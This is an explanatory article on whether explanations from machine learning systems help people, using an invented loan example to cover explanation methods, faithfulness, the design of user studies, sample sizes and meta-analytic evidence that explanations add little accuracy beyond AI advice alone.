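# Do Explanations of Machine Learning Systems Help People? How It Is Tested and What the Tests Found

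## Kinds of explanation and what they are meant to do

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine learning systems understandable to people. A machine learning system learns a pattern from past examples, and the resulting model applies it to new cases. The model may estimate whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant will turn up for trial. A modern model can contain millions of interconnected variables, and even its developers cannot tell from them why it gave a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed hundreds of methods for producing explanations. An explanation here means information for a person about why a model gave a particular output, or about how the model works in general.

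The people who build and buy these methods expect them to help both those who use a model and those affected by its decisions. A doctor or loan officer who sees the model's reasons is supposed to decide better and to trust the model as much as its reliability warrants. The patient or borrower is supposed to get fairer treatment, someone to hold responsible and some say in the decision. These are claims about effects on people, so testing them means showing people explanations and measuring what changes.

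### One loan application

In an invented example, a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan. She missed one credit card payment last year and has lived at the same address for eight years. The lender's model estimates her chance of repaying at 45%, compared with 70% for the average applicant. The lender's cut-off is 60%, so the loan officer sees a recommendation to refuse.

The officer's screen might add a feature attribution, which scores or highlights the parts of the input (the features) that pushed the output one way or the other. It could show that income took off 18 points, a missed payment took off 12, and the address added 5. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is one of two methods that dominate the literature. It runs many altered copies of the application through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results,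 counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the sum describe the model's behaviour only for applications similar to this one.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), starts at the average output of 70%, adds the facts about the applicant one at a time, and records how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages each fact's steps over all possible orders. The resulting shares add up exactly to the 25-point gap between the average output and this applicant's. Going through every order takes a lot of computation, so software estimates the shares, often by assuming that the features are unrelated, though income and address, for instance, may well be related.

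Practitioners mostly use feature attribution. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanations, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution, with 16 different techniques among them.

For images, the same idea takes the form of a heat map. Suppose the loan is for a used car and a second model values the car from a photograph. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out some of them at a time and measures how the valuation changes. It then colours the patches that mattered. If the bonnet is coloured, the officer knows that it affected the valuation, but not whether the model responded to a dent, the paint or a reflection.

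The screen could instead show the three earlier borrowers most like this one and what happened to their loans. Researchers call these similar cases nearest neighbours. The officer has to work out for herself how the borrowers are alike. Wang and Yin tested nearest neighbours alongside other kinds of explanation in an experiment with 2,008 participants, one of the studies listed in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025).

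A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. In their definition, some variables take new values, all the others stay constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. Producing one doesn't require looking inside the model. However, several different changes may each be enough, and the smallest may be useless to the applicant if it involves something she cannot alter. Holding everything else constant can also be unrealistic, because such a rise in income often means a new job, and the model may also use time in the current job as an input.

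The lender could instead replace the complicated model with one simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules that refuses anyone who earns under £35,000 and missed a payment in the past year, and approves everyone else. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A weighted sum of five features is easy to read, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can be expected to follow one with hundreds or thousands, even if every weight is shown. Many current systems, including language models, have no known readable equivalent.

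Finally, a language model could write the officer a paragraph: the applicant's income is modest for the sum requested, and a recent missed payment suggests some strain, although her settled address counts in her favour. This is the most pleasant of the six to read. It is also the easiest to produce without any connection to the scoring model, since a language model that sees only the application and the refusal can compose it. (Where a language model makes the decision itself, the explanation may be the reasoning it displays on the way to its answer.)

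### Faithful, convincing and useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paragraph about the settled address is plausible, but the loan officer cannot tell whether it is faithful by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to models that are supposedly readable by design. For example, researchers had treated the attention weights inside language-processing networks as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

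Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input. If the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 12 points, then deleting it and running the model again should raise her score. Such tests are indirect, and the result can depend on how one deletes a feature (leaving income blank is different from setting it to zero). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may be at odds with faithfulness in the explanations language models give of themselves.

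A convincing but unfaithful explanation can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) describes an experiment with a bail model built from if-then rules that used race and gender. In it, 41 law students saw either the rules themselves or one of three simplified explanations of them, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead. Each figure is based on only about ten students, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

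The misleading explanation matched the model's output in 98.2% of cases. This was possible because when other facts about a defendant are correlated with race, rules that never mention race can reproduce the decisions of a model that depends on it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for the extreme case where two features always take the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation cites the other, the explanation will always match the model's output but give the wrong reason. A lender could hide its use of ethnicity in the same way by citing postcodes.

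Faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation useful either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 online participants jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B) among random bumps of similar size, and a heat map coloured the stretch that had supposedly determined the AI's answer. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. In the group whose heat maps marked exactly the right stretch, participants were correct 69% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Some scored high while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could name the rule. A perfect score may have been impossible because some curves were ambiguous, but many participants still got little from a correct explanation.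 Incorrect heat maps did lower accuracy, which fell to 54% when they covered only 70% of the right stretch.

An explanation can also be true but empty, giving no real reason for the advice. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a chess study in which some players got advice with empty remarks like "This move is the most advantageous", while others got real reasons, such as that the move forked the king and rook. On later puzzles without help, the players who had been given real reasons scored higher, yet the two groups did not differ detectably in how satisfying or explanatory they rated the advice. The study was small, with 70 people left in the test analysis, and contrary to one of its main predictions, empty explanations did not satisfy players more than no explanation. Still, the mismatch between ratings and scores is reason enough not to treat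 users' satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that it helped them.

An explanation can also improve people's decisions without giving the model's true reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to ignore advice that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. Better decisions in an experiment therefore do not establish that the explanations were faithful. Anyone who needs the true reasons, such as a judge or an auditor, has to test for faithfulness separately.

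### Who gets an explanation, and what for

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications to collect what different people are supposed to gain from explanations. They distinguish five classes of people. Users are the decision-makers, such as the loan officer, who see the model's advice and then decide. They want a system they can work with, and they want to trust it as much as its quality warrants. Affected parties are the decision subjects, the people the decision is about, who mainly want fair and ethical treatment. Developers want to check that the model works as intended and to improve it. Deployers, such as the bank's managers, want staff to accept the system and want it to comply with the law. Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable when things go wrong.

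One explanation rarely suits all of them. The applicant can use the information that £45,000 would have been enough, but it does little to help the officer judge whether 45% is a sensible estimate for her. Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for explanations given to decision subjects: to help them understand the decision, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change next time. Some legal systems already give people a right to reasons for certain decisions.

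Five promised benefits of explanations recur in this literature. The table shows what each would mean for the loan. It also shows how many of the sources listed in Langer and colleagues' table only assert the benefit and how many tested it.

| Promise | What would have to happen | Only assert it | Tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | The officer approves more borrowers who repay and refuses more who would not | 16 | 3 |
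| Deserved trust | Her trust in the model rises if the model is good and falls if it is poor | 67 | 11 |
| Fairness | Refusals and errors fall more evenly across groups | 31 | 3 |
| Accountability | After a wrongful refusal, someone can trace the mistake and establish who answers for it | 23 | 2 |
| Autonomy | The officer still makes up her own mind, and the applicant can contest or change the outcome | 9 | 0 |

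The figures for better decisions come from the nearest entry in the original list, which covers working effectively with a system. For trust, the most commonly promised benefit, assertions outnumbered tests by six to one. Of the 11 sources that tested trust, two found a clear effect. The count ends in early 2021, and later studies have added to it.

Langer and colleagues also draw a distinction, most important for fairness, between a system being fair and a person being able to tell whether it is. Explanations directly help people judge whether a system is fair. If the loan officer learns that postcode lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, she may suspect discrimination, but the model goes on discriminating until somebody changes it. The gap is smaller for autonomy, because an officer who understands a recommendation is, to that extent, already deciding more freely. A study that reports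 "explanations improved fairness" may therefore have measured how evenly errors were distributed, how well people detected bias, or only how fair people said the system was.

### How often anyone checks

The most quoted figure on testing comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), where human evaluations were found in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and collected the 18,254 whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI" or put a word like "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They then kept only the 253 in which "human", "user" or a close variant came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these by hand. Sixteen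 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 had one.

The second filter is very narrow. It does not match "user study", probably the most common name for such work, because "study" is not on the list. It also misses abstracts that report results from "200 participants" and papers that describe their experiment only in the main text. The search left out workshop papers and anything not in English. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, without claiming to help lay users. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested anything on people.

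A newer count gives a similar result. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, 88% agreed with their own. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness and 11% included a user study. Eleven per cent of 617 is about 68 papers, more than half of the total that Suh and colleagues found for the whole field over a decade, so that earlier search must have missed many. The newer count excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

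Even the 128 papers are weaker evidence than the word "validate" suggests. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred the new explanation to one with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

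## Setting up the comparison

To find out whether explanations help the loan officer, a researcher needs to know how well the officer would have decided without them. The researcher can compare against decisions made with only the model's recommendation or with no model at all, and this choice can completely change the result.

### The four conditions

Suppose the lender takes a batch of old loans, for which it already knows who repaid, and has its officers judge them afresh. It splits the officers at random into three groups. One group sees only the applications. Another also sees the model's recommendations, which is AI-only support. The last group sees the recommendations together with feature attributions. The lender then scores the model's own recommendations on the same loans, which needs no participants. The results here are invented:

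| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 65% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| Officer with AI-only support | 72% |
| Officer with recommendation and explanation | 73% |

Officers with explanations did 8 points better than officers working alone. Officers who saw only the recommendation reached 72%, 7 points better than those working alone, so the explanation added 1 point. Without the recommendation-only group, the lender could not have separated the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, and might well have attributed all 8 points to the explanation.

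Many published experiments lack a suitable comparison. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) narrowed his search to 235 reports that measured how well people performed with explanations, then excluded 82 because they had neither an unaided nor an AI-only control group. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that 55.9% of experiments with heat maps had a baseline without explanations.

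The lender needs the model-alone figure to judge complementary performance, which means that person and model together do better than either does alone. In the table, the pair falls short of this because officers with explanations reached 73%, while following the model every time would have given 75%. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) call complementary performance "synergy" in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, and measure it as the gap between the pair and whichever of the two does better alone. Here, explanations improved decisions without producing complementary performance. A pair can also achieve complementary performance without any explanation.

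The two groups that see the model's advice should differ only in the explanation. If one screen shows "refuse" and the other shows "refuse, 45% chance of repaying" plus the attribution, the experiment also tests the effect of the percentage. Haag had to pool AI-only groups that saw just a prediction with others that also saw a confidence score, and he lists this as a limitation.

The model's error rate matters too, because an explanation that works by exposing mistakes can only help when the model makes some. In a puzzle experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) chose the items so that every AI-supported group saw six right answers and four wrong ones from the AI. This makes the comparison between groups fair, but an explanation that helps people using a model that errs 40% of the time may do nothing for those using one that errs 5% of the time.

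Participants also need enough information to catch the mistakes. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that in many experiments even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out the right answer. Before running an experiment, a researcher can estimate how much accuracy could improve. If the estimate is near zero, there is no point in running the experiment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this estimate for two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether reviews were positive. Better use of the information in the cases themselves could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over AI-only support.

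### The task

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, which differ in cost and in how closely they reproduce the real decision.

- **No people.** Researchers score the explanation by a formula, for instance by counting how many features it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of explanation works.
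- **People on simplified tasks.** Participants, usually lay people, might choose the better of two explanations, say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, or guess the model's output from the input and the explanation. Guessing the output is called forward simulation, and Baer and colleagues' experiment with the jagged curves was of this type.
- **People on real tasks.** Loan officers decide on loan applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by a human expert make an important baseline here.

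Simplified tasks are popular because they are cheap and researchers can control them. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments in which people chose medicines for aliens or estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture. Anyone can do these tasks without training, but Lai and colleagues note that the results may not hold in real applications.

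*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from forward simulation carry over to decisions. The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified version, called a proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer. In the real version, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 had the AI's advice without explanations, and 65 had advice with explanations, seeing each type of explanation for half of the meals.

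On the proxy task, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and 62% said they would prefer to use that version. On the real task, however, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. People guessed correctly 64% of the time with either explanation on the proxy task, and they also did about equally well overall with either one on the real task. But when the AI was wrong on the real task, people who saw similar meals still answered correctly 63% of the time, against 48% for those who saw ingredients, the explanation most people preferred. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

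They suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone deciding about a meal can just glance at the recommendation. In a follow-up consistent with this, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had on the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them read carefully what they would otherwise have skimmed, but most were graduate students, which could also explain the difference.

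The real task also shows why the AI-only group matters. Participants were correct 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with AI support but no explanations, and 74% with both. Without the 19 people in the AI-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points instead of 6. Participants who got explanations were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which was correct 75% of the time, so there was no complementary performance.

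Forward simulation is still a useful test for a developer who needs to predict where a model will fail, because it measures that task directly. But a good score on it is weak evidence that the loan officer will make better decisions.

The researcher also has to choose when the advice appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow advice only when they should. Twenty of them used more than one step, typically having participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Asking for participants' own answers first lets the researcher see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. It may also change behaviour, because an officer who has already committed to an answer has a reason to examine a recommendation that disagrees with it. The experiment should show the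 recommendation at once if the lender's software does.

### Participants and what they stand to lose

Loan officers know about lending, but 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an online study involving credit limits, 81% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with how people apply for one. Testing novices can bias a result in either direction. An officer might see from an explanation that the model has marked down a teacher for an income gap that is only her summer holiday. A novice might miss this, so a test on novices would undervalue the explanation. But a novice might also learn from an attribution that missed payments matter, which officers already know, so the test would overvalue the explanation.

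Novices recruited online also have less at stake. A loan officer who approves a bad loan may be held responsible for it. An online participant on a flat fee earns the same whatever she decides, and earns more per hour if she accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by paid online workers. Researchers mentioned a bonus in only 52 of the studies, and rarely explained how they chose the amount. They discussed how the incentives might have affected their results in twelve studies, and did not mention payment at all in eight.

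The form of the bonus matters as well as its size. One of these studies paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% right, which gives participants who are sure of passing or failing no reason to try harder. Another added 5 cents for each correct answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one, so every decision affected the participant's pay.

It is less clear that bonuses change how people use advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers, and those with access to advice were correct more often. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked an AI's work, and a bonus for accuracy neither raised overall accuracy nor seemed to reduce overreliance (following wrong advice). Kaur and colleagues found the same disagreement in older studies. The tasks differed too much to say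 why.

They advise researchers to decide first which behaviour they want to encourage, then the base pay, and only then whether a bonus would help and how to calculate it. For the lender, a default might cost five times what a good loan earns. With a bonus for each correct answer, participants would lose the same amount for approving a bad loan as for refusing a good one, which would encourage them to approve too many loans. A bonus that reflected the lender's losses would deduct five times as much for the first mistake as for the second.

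Participants in these experiments also get little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that participants typically had one session, no practice, and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. The median number of decisions was 30. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain these results. A real loan officer learns who defaulted, but only months later, so experiments with immediate feedback and experiments with no feedback both differ from her situation.

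### Different people or the same people twice

The lender's experiment had a between-subjects design because each officer worked under only one condition. In a within-subjects design, each officer would work under several, for example by handling 12 loans with AI-only support and 12 with explanations. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), slightly over 55% of user studies on explanations are between-subjects.

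A within-subjects design compares each officer with herself, so differences in skill between officers cancel out and the experiment needs fewer officers. Its weakness is carry-over, in which one condition affects behaviour in the next. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 72% to 76% because they teach officers that the model undervalues the self-employed. If half the officers start with explanations, they will remember this when the explanations are removed and will still score 76%. The other half, who start with AI-only support, will score 72% in that condition. The AI-only average is then 74%, and the measured benefit is 2 points instead of 4.

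Researchers usually have half the participants take the conditions in the opposite order. This evens out the effects of tiredness and general practice, but it cannot remove carry-over that runs in only one direction, as here. Haag therefore excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several kinds of support, and dropped 47 reports for unsuitable designs. A reasonable compromise is a mixed design like that of Buçinca and colleagues, who kept the no-AI, AI-only and explanation groups separate but let the same people try both types of explanation.

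The order of the cases could also matter, since an officer who sees the model fail on the first two loans may lose confidence in it for the rest. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports only small effects of order in two experiments with 713 people who gave feedback to correct a model. Still, researchers can easily put the errors in the same positions for every group, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

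### How many people

Haag's pooled estimate of the average benefit of adding explanations to AI advice is a standardised mean difference of 0.09. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points.

Two groups will differ a little by chance even if explanations do nothing. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) explains that researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists.

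1. With *n* people in each group, the gap between the averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in standard deviations.
2. To pass the 5% test, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors.
3. For 80% of experiments to pass, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above that line, or 2.8 in all.
4. So the true gap *d* must equal 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*².
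5. For *d* = 0.09, *n* = 15.68 / 0.0081, or about 1,900 people per group.

The required number grows with the square of the precision, so halving the effect quadruples the sample.

| Standardised mean difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.09 | 1,936 |

Existing studies are far smaller. Haag's estimate rests on 7,706 people in 68 comparisons, or about 113 per comparison and 57 per group. With 57 people per group, an experiment has about an 8% chance of finding a significant result if the true difference is 0.09, barely above the 5% chance if explanations did nothing. To reach significance, it has to show a difference of at least 0.37, about four times the true one. Small studies that report a significant benefit will therefore tend to exaggerate it badly. The largest between-subjects study that *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* mentions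 had 1,250 participants in five conditions, or about 250 in each.

Peters and Carman found no power analysis in 111 of 126 quantitative studies of explanations. Researchers who do one often assume a "medium" effect, conventionally about 0.5. On that assumption, *Explanation Navigator* gives a planned sample of 53 people per condition, and *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) gives a minimum of 106 per group. These numbers are adequate if the effect is medium, but 0.5 is more than five times the average effect that Haag found.

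That average covers very different tasks, and a particular explanation may do much better. The lender need not plan for 0.09 if it has reason to expect more, or if a gain that small would not repay the cost of the software. It should start from the smallest improvement that would change its decision. Borrowing a sample size from another experiment is risky. In *OpenHEXAI* (2024), the same power calculation on results from six conditions gave a required sample of 154 participants when the task used German credit records and 22,395 when it used RCDV, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending.

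A study can use fewer people by testing each person under both conditions or by having each person make more decisions. If officers' scores under the two conditions correlate at 0.5, the first approach (a within-subjects design) needs about 970 people in total to detect a standardized effect of 0.09, compared with almost 3,900 for two separate groups. This assumes no carry-over, meaning that working under one condition doesn't affect an officer's score under the other. For the second approach, suppose officers average 72% and their true ability varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. Detecting a 1-point gain between separate groups then takes about 2,300 officers per group with 24 loans each, or 1,300 with 96 loans each. Adding more loans can't reduce this below about 1,000 per group, because the officers themselves differ in ability.

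For the same reason, 24 answers from one person should not be counted as answers from 24 people. When Buçinca and colleagues tested the 6-point gain from explanations, their reported statistics match a test that treated all 2,016 answers as independent, though they came from only 84 people. If some of the 19 people in the AI-only group happened to know less about food, that test would overstate the certainty of the result. A mixed-effects model avoids this problem by estimating the differences between people alongside the effect of the condition. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) shows how to choose a sample size for such a model. The researchers fitted it to a pilot with 57 people, entered the effects they expected, simulated experiments of various sizes and settled on 300 participants.

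### What to fix in advance

A researcher who sees the data first can always find some measure or subgroup in which explanations helped. To rule this out, researchers register the study by posting a dated plan in a public archive before they collect anything. Haag counted the lack of such a plan, or the exclusion of more than 10% of participants, as a possible source of bias. The lender's plan would state:

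- the conditions, including AI-only support, and exactly what appears on each screen;
- the loans, how often the model is wrong about them and where in the sequence its errors fall;
- who takes part, how a right or wrong decision affects their pay, and whether they find out the outcomes;
- one main measure and the one comparison that will settle the question;
- the smallest gain worth detecting, the sample it requires and the point at which recruitment stops;
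- the grounds for excluding a participant, and an analysis that allows for repeated answers from the same person.

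## Measuring whether decisions become more accurate

Accuracy is the simplest of the promised benefits to measure. Dozens of experiments have compared people who saw a model's advice with an explanation to people who saw only the advice. On average, those who saw the explanation scored about one percentage point higher, but the most carefully run experiments don't establish whether there was any gain at all.

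### The average across experiments

The fullest evidence comes from Haag's meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise results. Haag first excluded reports that lacked a suitable control group or had the same people work under several kinds of support. He then excluded another 37 because he could not express their results as right or wrong answers, 19 because participants saw no explanation during the task, 15 because participants were guessing the model's output, and 8 because he could not obtain the standard deviations. That left 27 articles containing 33 studies, in which participants judged, for example, whether a beer review was positive, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a borrower would repay.

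These exclusions make the results comparable, but the average does not apply to tasks such as estimating a house price or ranking job applicants. It also leaves out experiments in which people studied explanations first and made decisions later, which would show whether people learn anything lasting from the explanations.

Haag compared AI advice that came with an explanation to no support (4,589 participants) and to AI advice alone (7,706 participants). The last column of the table converts his results into percentage points, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

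| Advice with explanation, compared with | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 (2.8 to 7.6) |
| AI-only support | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.6) |
| AI-only support, low-risk studies | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) |
| AI-only support, high-risk studies | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 2.8 (1.1 to 4.5) |
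| AI-only support, without high-risk studies | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 0.7 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

A standard deviation of ten points is a reasonable assumption. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists standard deviations of about 5 to 12 points for similar experiments, so an effect of 0.09 would equal between 0.4 and 1.1 points. At ten points, a loan officer with explanations would get about one more loan right in every hundred.

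Most of the improvement over working alone clearly comes from the advice and not from the explanation. The difference between the first two rows is not the exact effect of the advice, because the rows come from different sets of experiments.

### Weaker experiments report larger gains

"Risk" in the table means risk of bias. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which includes how the researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded afterwards, and whether they could have chosen which results to report. He judged the risk low in 17 studies, high in 4 and somewhere between in 12. The main problem was that researchers did not explain how they had assigned people or check that the groups were alike at the start.

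In the low-risk studies, the benefit of adding explanations was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. In the high-risk studies, it was more than five times as large. The studies in between averaged 0.11. Haag calls this significant, but the interval in his table (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

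Four studies is a small sample, and the pattern does not appear in the comparison with no support, where the low-risk studies found the larger effect. But Haag was lenient in rating studies as low risk when their only fault was the lack of a plan registered in advance. Some of their authors may still have chosen the most flattering analysis. A separate test for missing unfavourable results found no sign of them. The figures are consistent with a true average gain of anywhere from nothing to about 1.5 points.

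The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated improvement over AI-only support was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for similar examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactual explanations. Only the interval for feature attributions excludes zero, but the other two are wide and also contain 0.11. The data are too sparse to rank the three kinds or to show that they are equally effective.

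### Earlier and broader syntheses

Schemmer and colleagues had reached a similar estimate four years earlier from nine articles. Their comparison with AI-only support covered 999 participants and gave an average effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag counted it as part of AI-only support. The two averages are close despite this difference, but they draw on some of the same experiments.

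Schemmer and colleagues also found that people given advice with explanations did better than people working unaided, by 0.72 for text but only 0.01 for tables of facts, such as a defendant's record. Because the unaided group had no advice at all, the difference between text and tables may come from the advice rather than the explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations work better for text.

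*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader analysis, covering 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Explanations hardly changed either figure. With explanations, the gain over people alone was 0.62 and the shortfall against the better of the two was 0.25, while without them the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise argues that explanations rarely enable complementary performance.

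Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to who does which part of the task. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's because they compared experiments that had explanations with other experiments that did not, and the two sets also differed in tasks, models and participants. Haag compared groups within the same experiment. Still, both methods point to an effect close to zero, which makes that result somewhat more credible.

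### Advice and explanation in a single experiment

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found a much larger benefit than the average. They asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that other workers had written for pay. Each condition had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The model was a weighted sum of the words in the review, and the heat map coloured the ten words with the largest weights.

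| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The review and the model's answer | 61.9% |
| The same, plus one similar genuine review and one similar fake | 69.7% |
| The review, the model's answer and a heat map | 72.5% |
| The review, the model's answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

The model's answer added 10.8 points, and the heat map added another 10.6.

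But those 10.6 points do not show that the heat map helped people judge the reviews. With it, they agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. If they had agreed that often without any idea of when the model was right, they would have been correct on 87% of the answers they accepted and 13% of those they rejected, or 71.2% overall. They actually scored 72.5%, so nearly all of their accuracy can be explained by how often they followed the model rather than by catching its mistakes.

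Lai and Tan also coloured words at random for another group, who agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only its answer. By the same arithmetic, that would bring their accuracy to about 67%, an improvement roughly half as large as the one from the real heat map. The one-sentence statement of the model's accuracy helped at least as much as the real heat map, and it raised people's accuracy even when it falsely put the model's at 50%. In this experiment, anything that led people to follow the model more often improved their decisions, because the model was much more accurate than they were.

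### Why experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement between experiments is due to chance. With 57 people per group, the average in Haag's data, an experiment on an explanation whose true effect is 0.09 can easily produce an estimate anywhere from −0.28 to 0.46. The same small effect can therefore lead one paper to report that explanations helped and another that they hurt. Haag identified five of the 68 comparisons as unusually far from the rest. Removing them barely changed the average, to 0.10, but reduced the share of variation that chance could not account for from 50% to 15%. Removing the most extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike, but the drop still suggests that most of the experiments agree more closely than their stated conclusions do.

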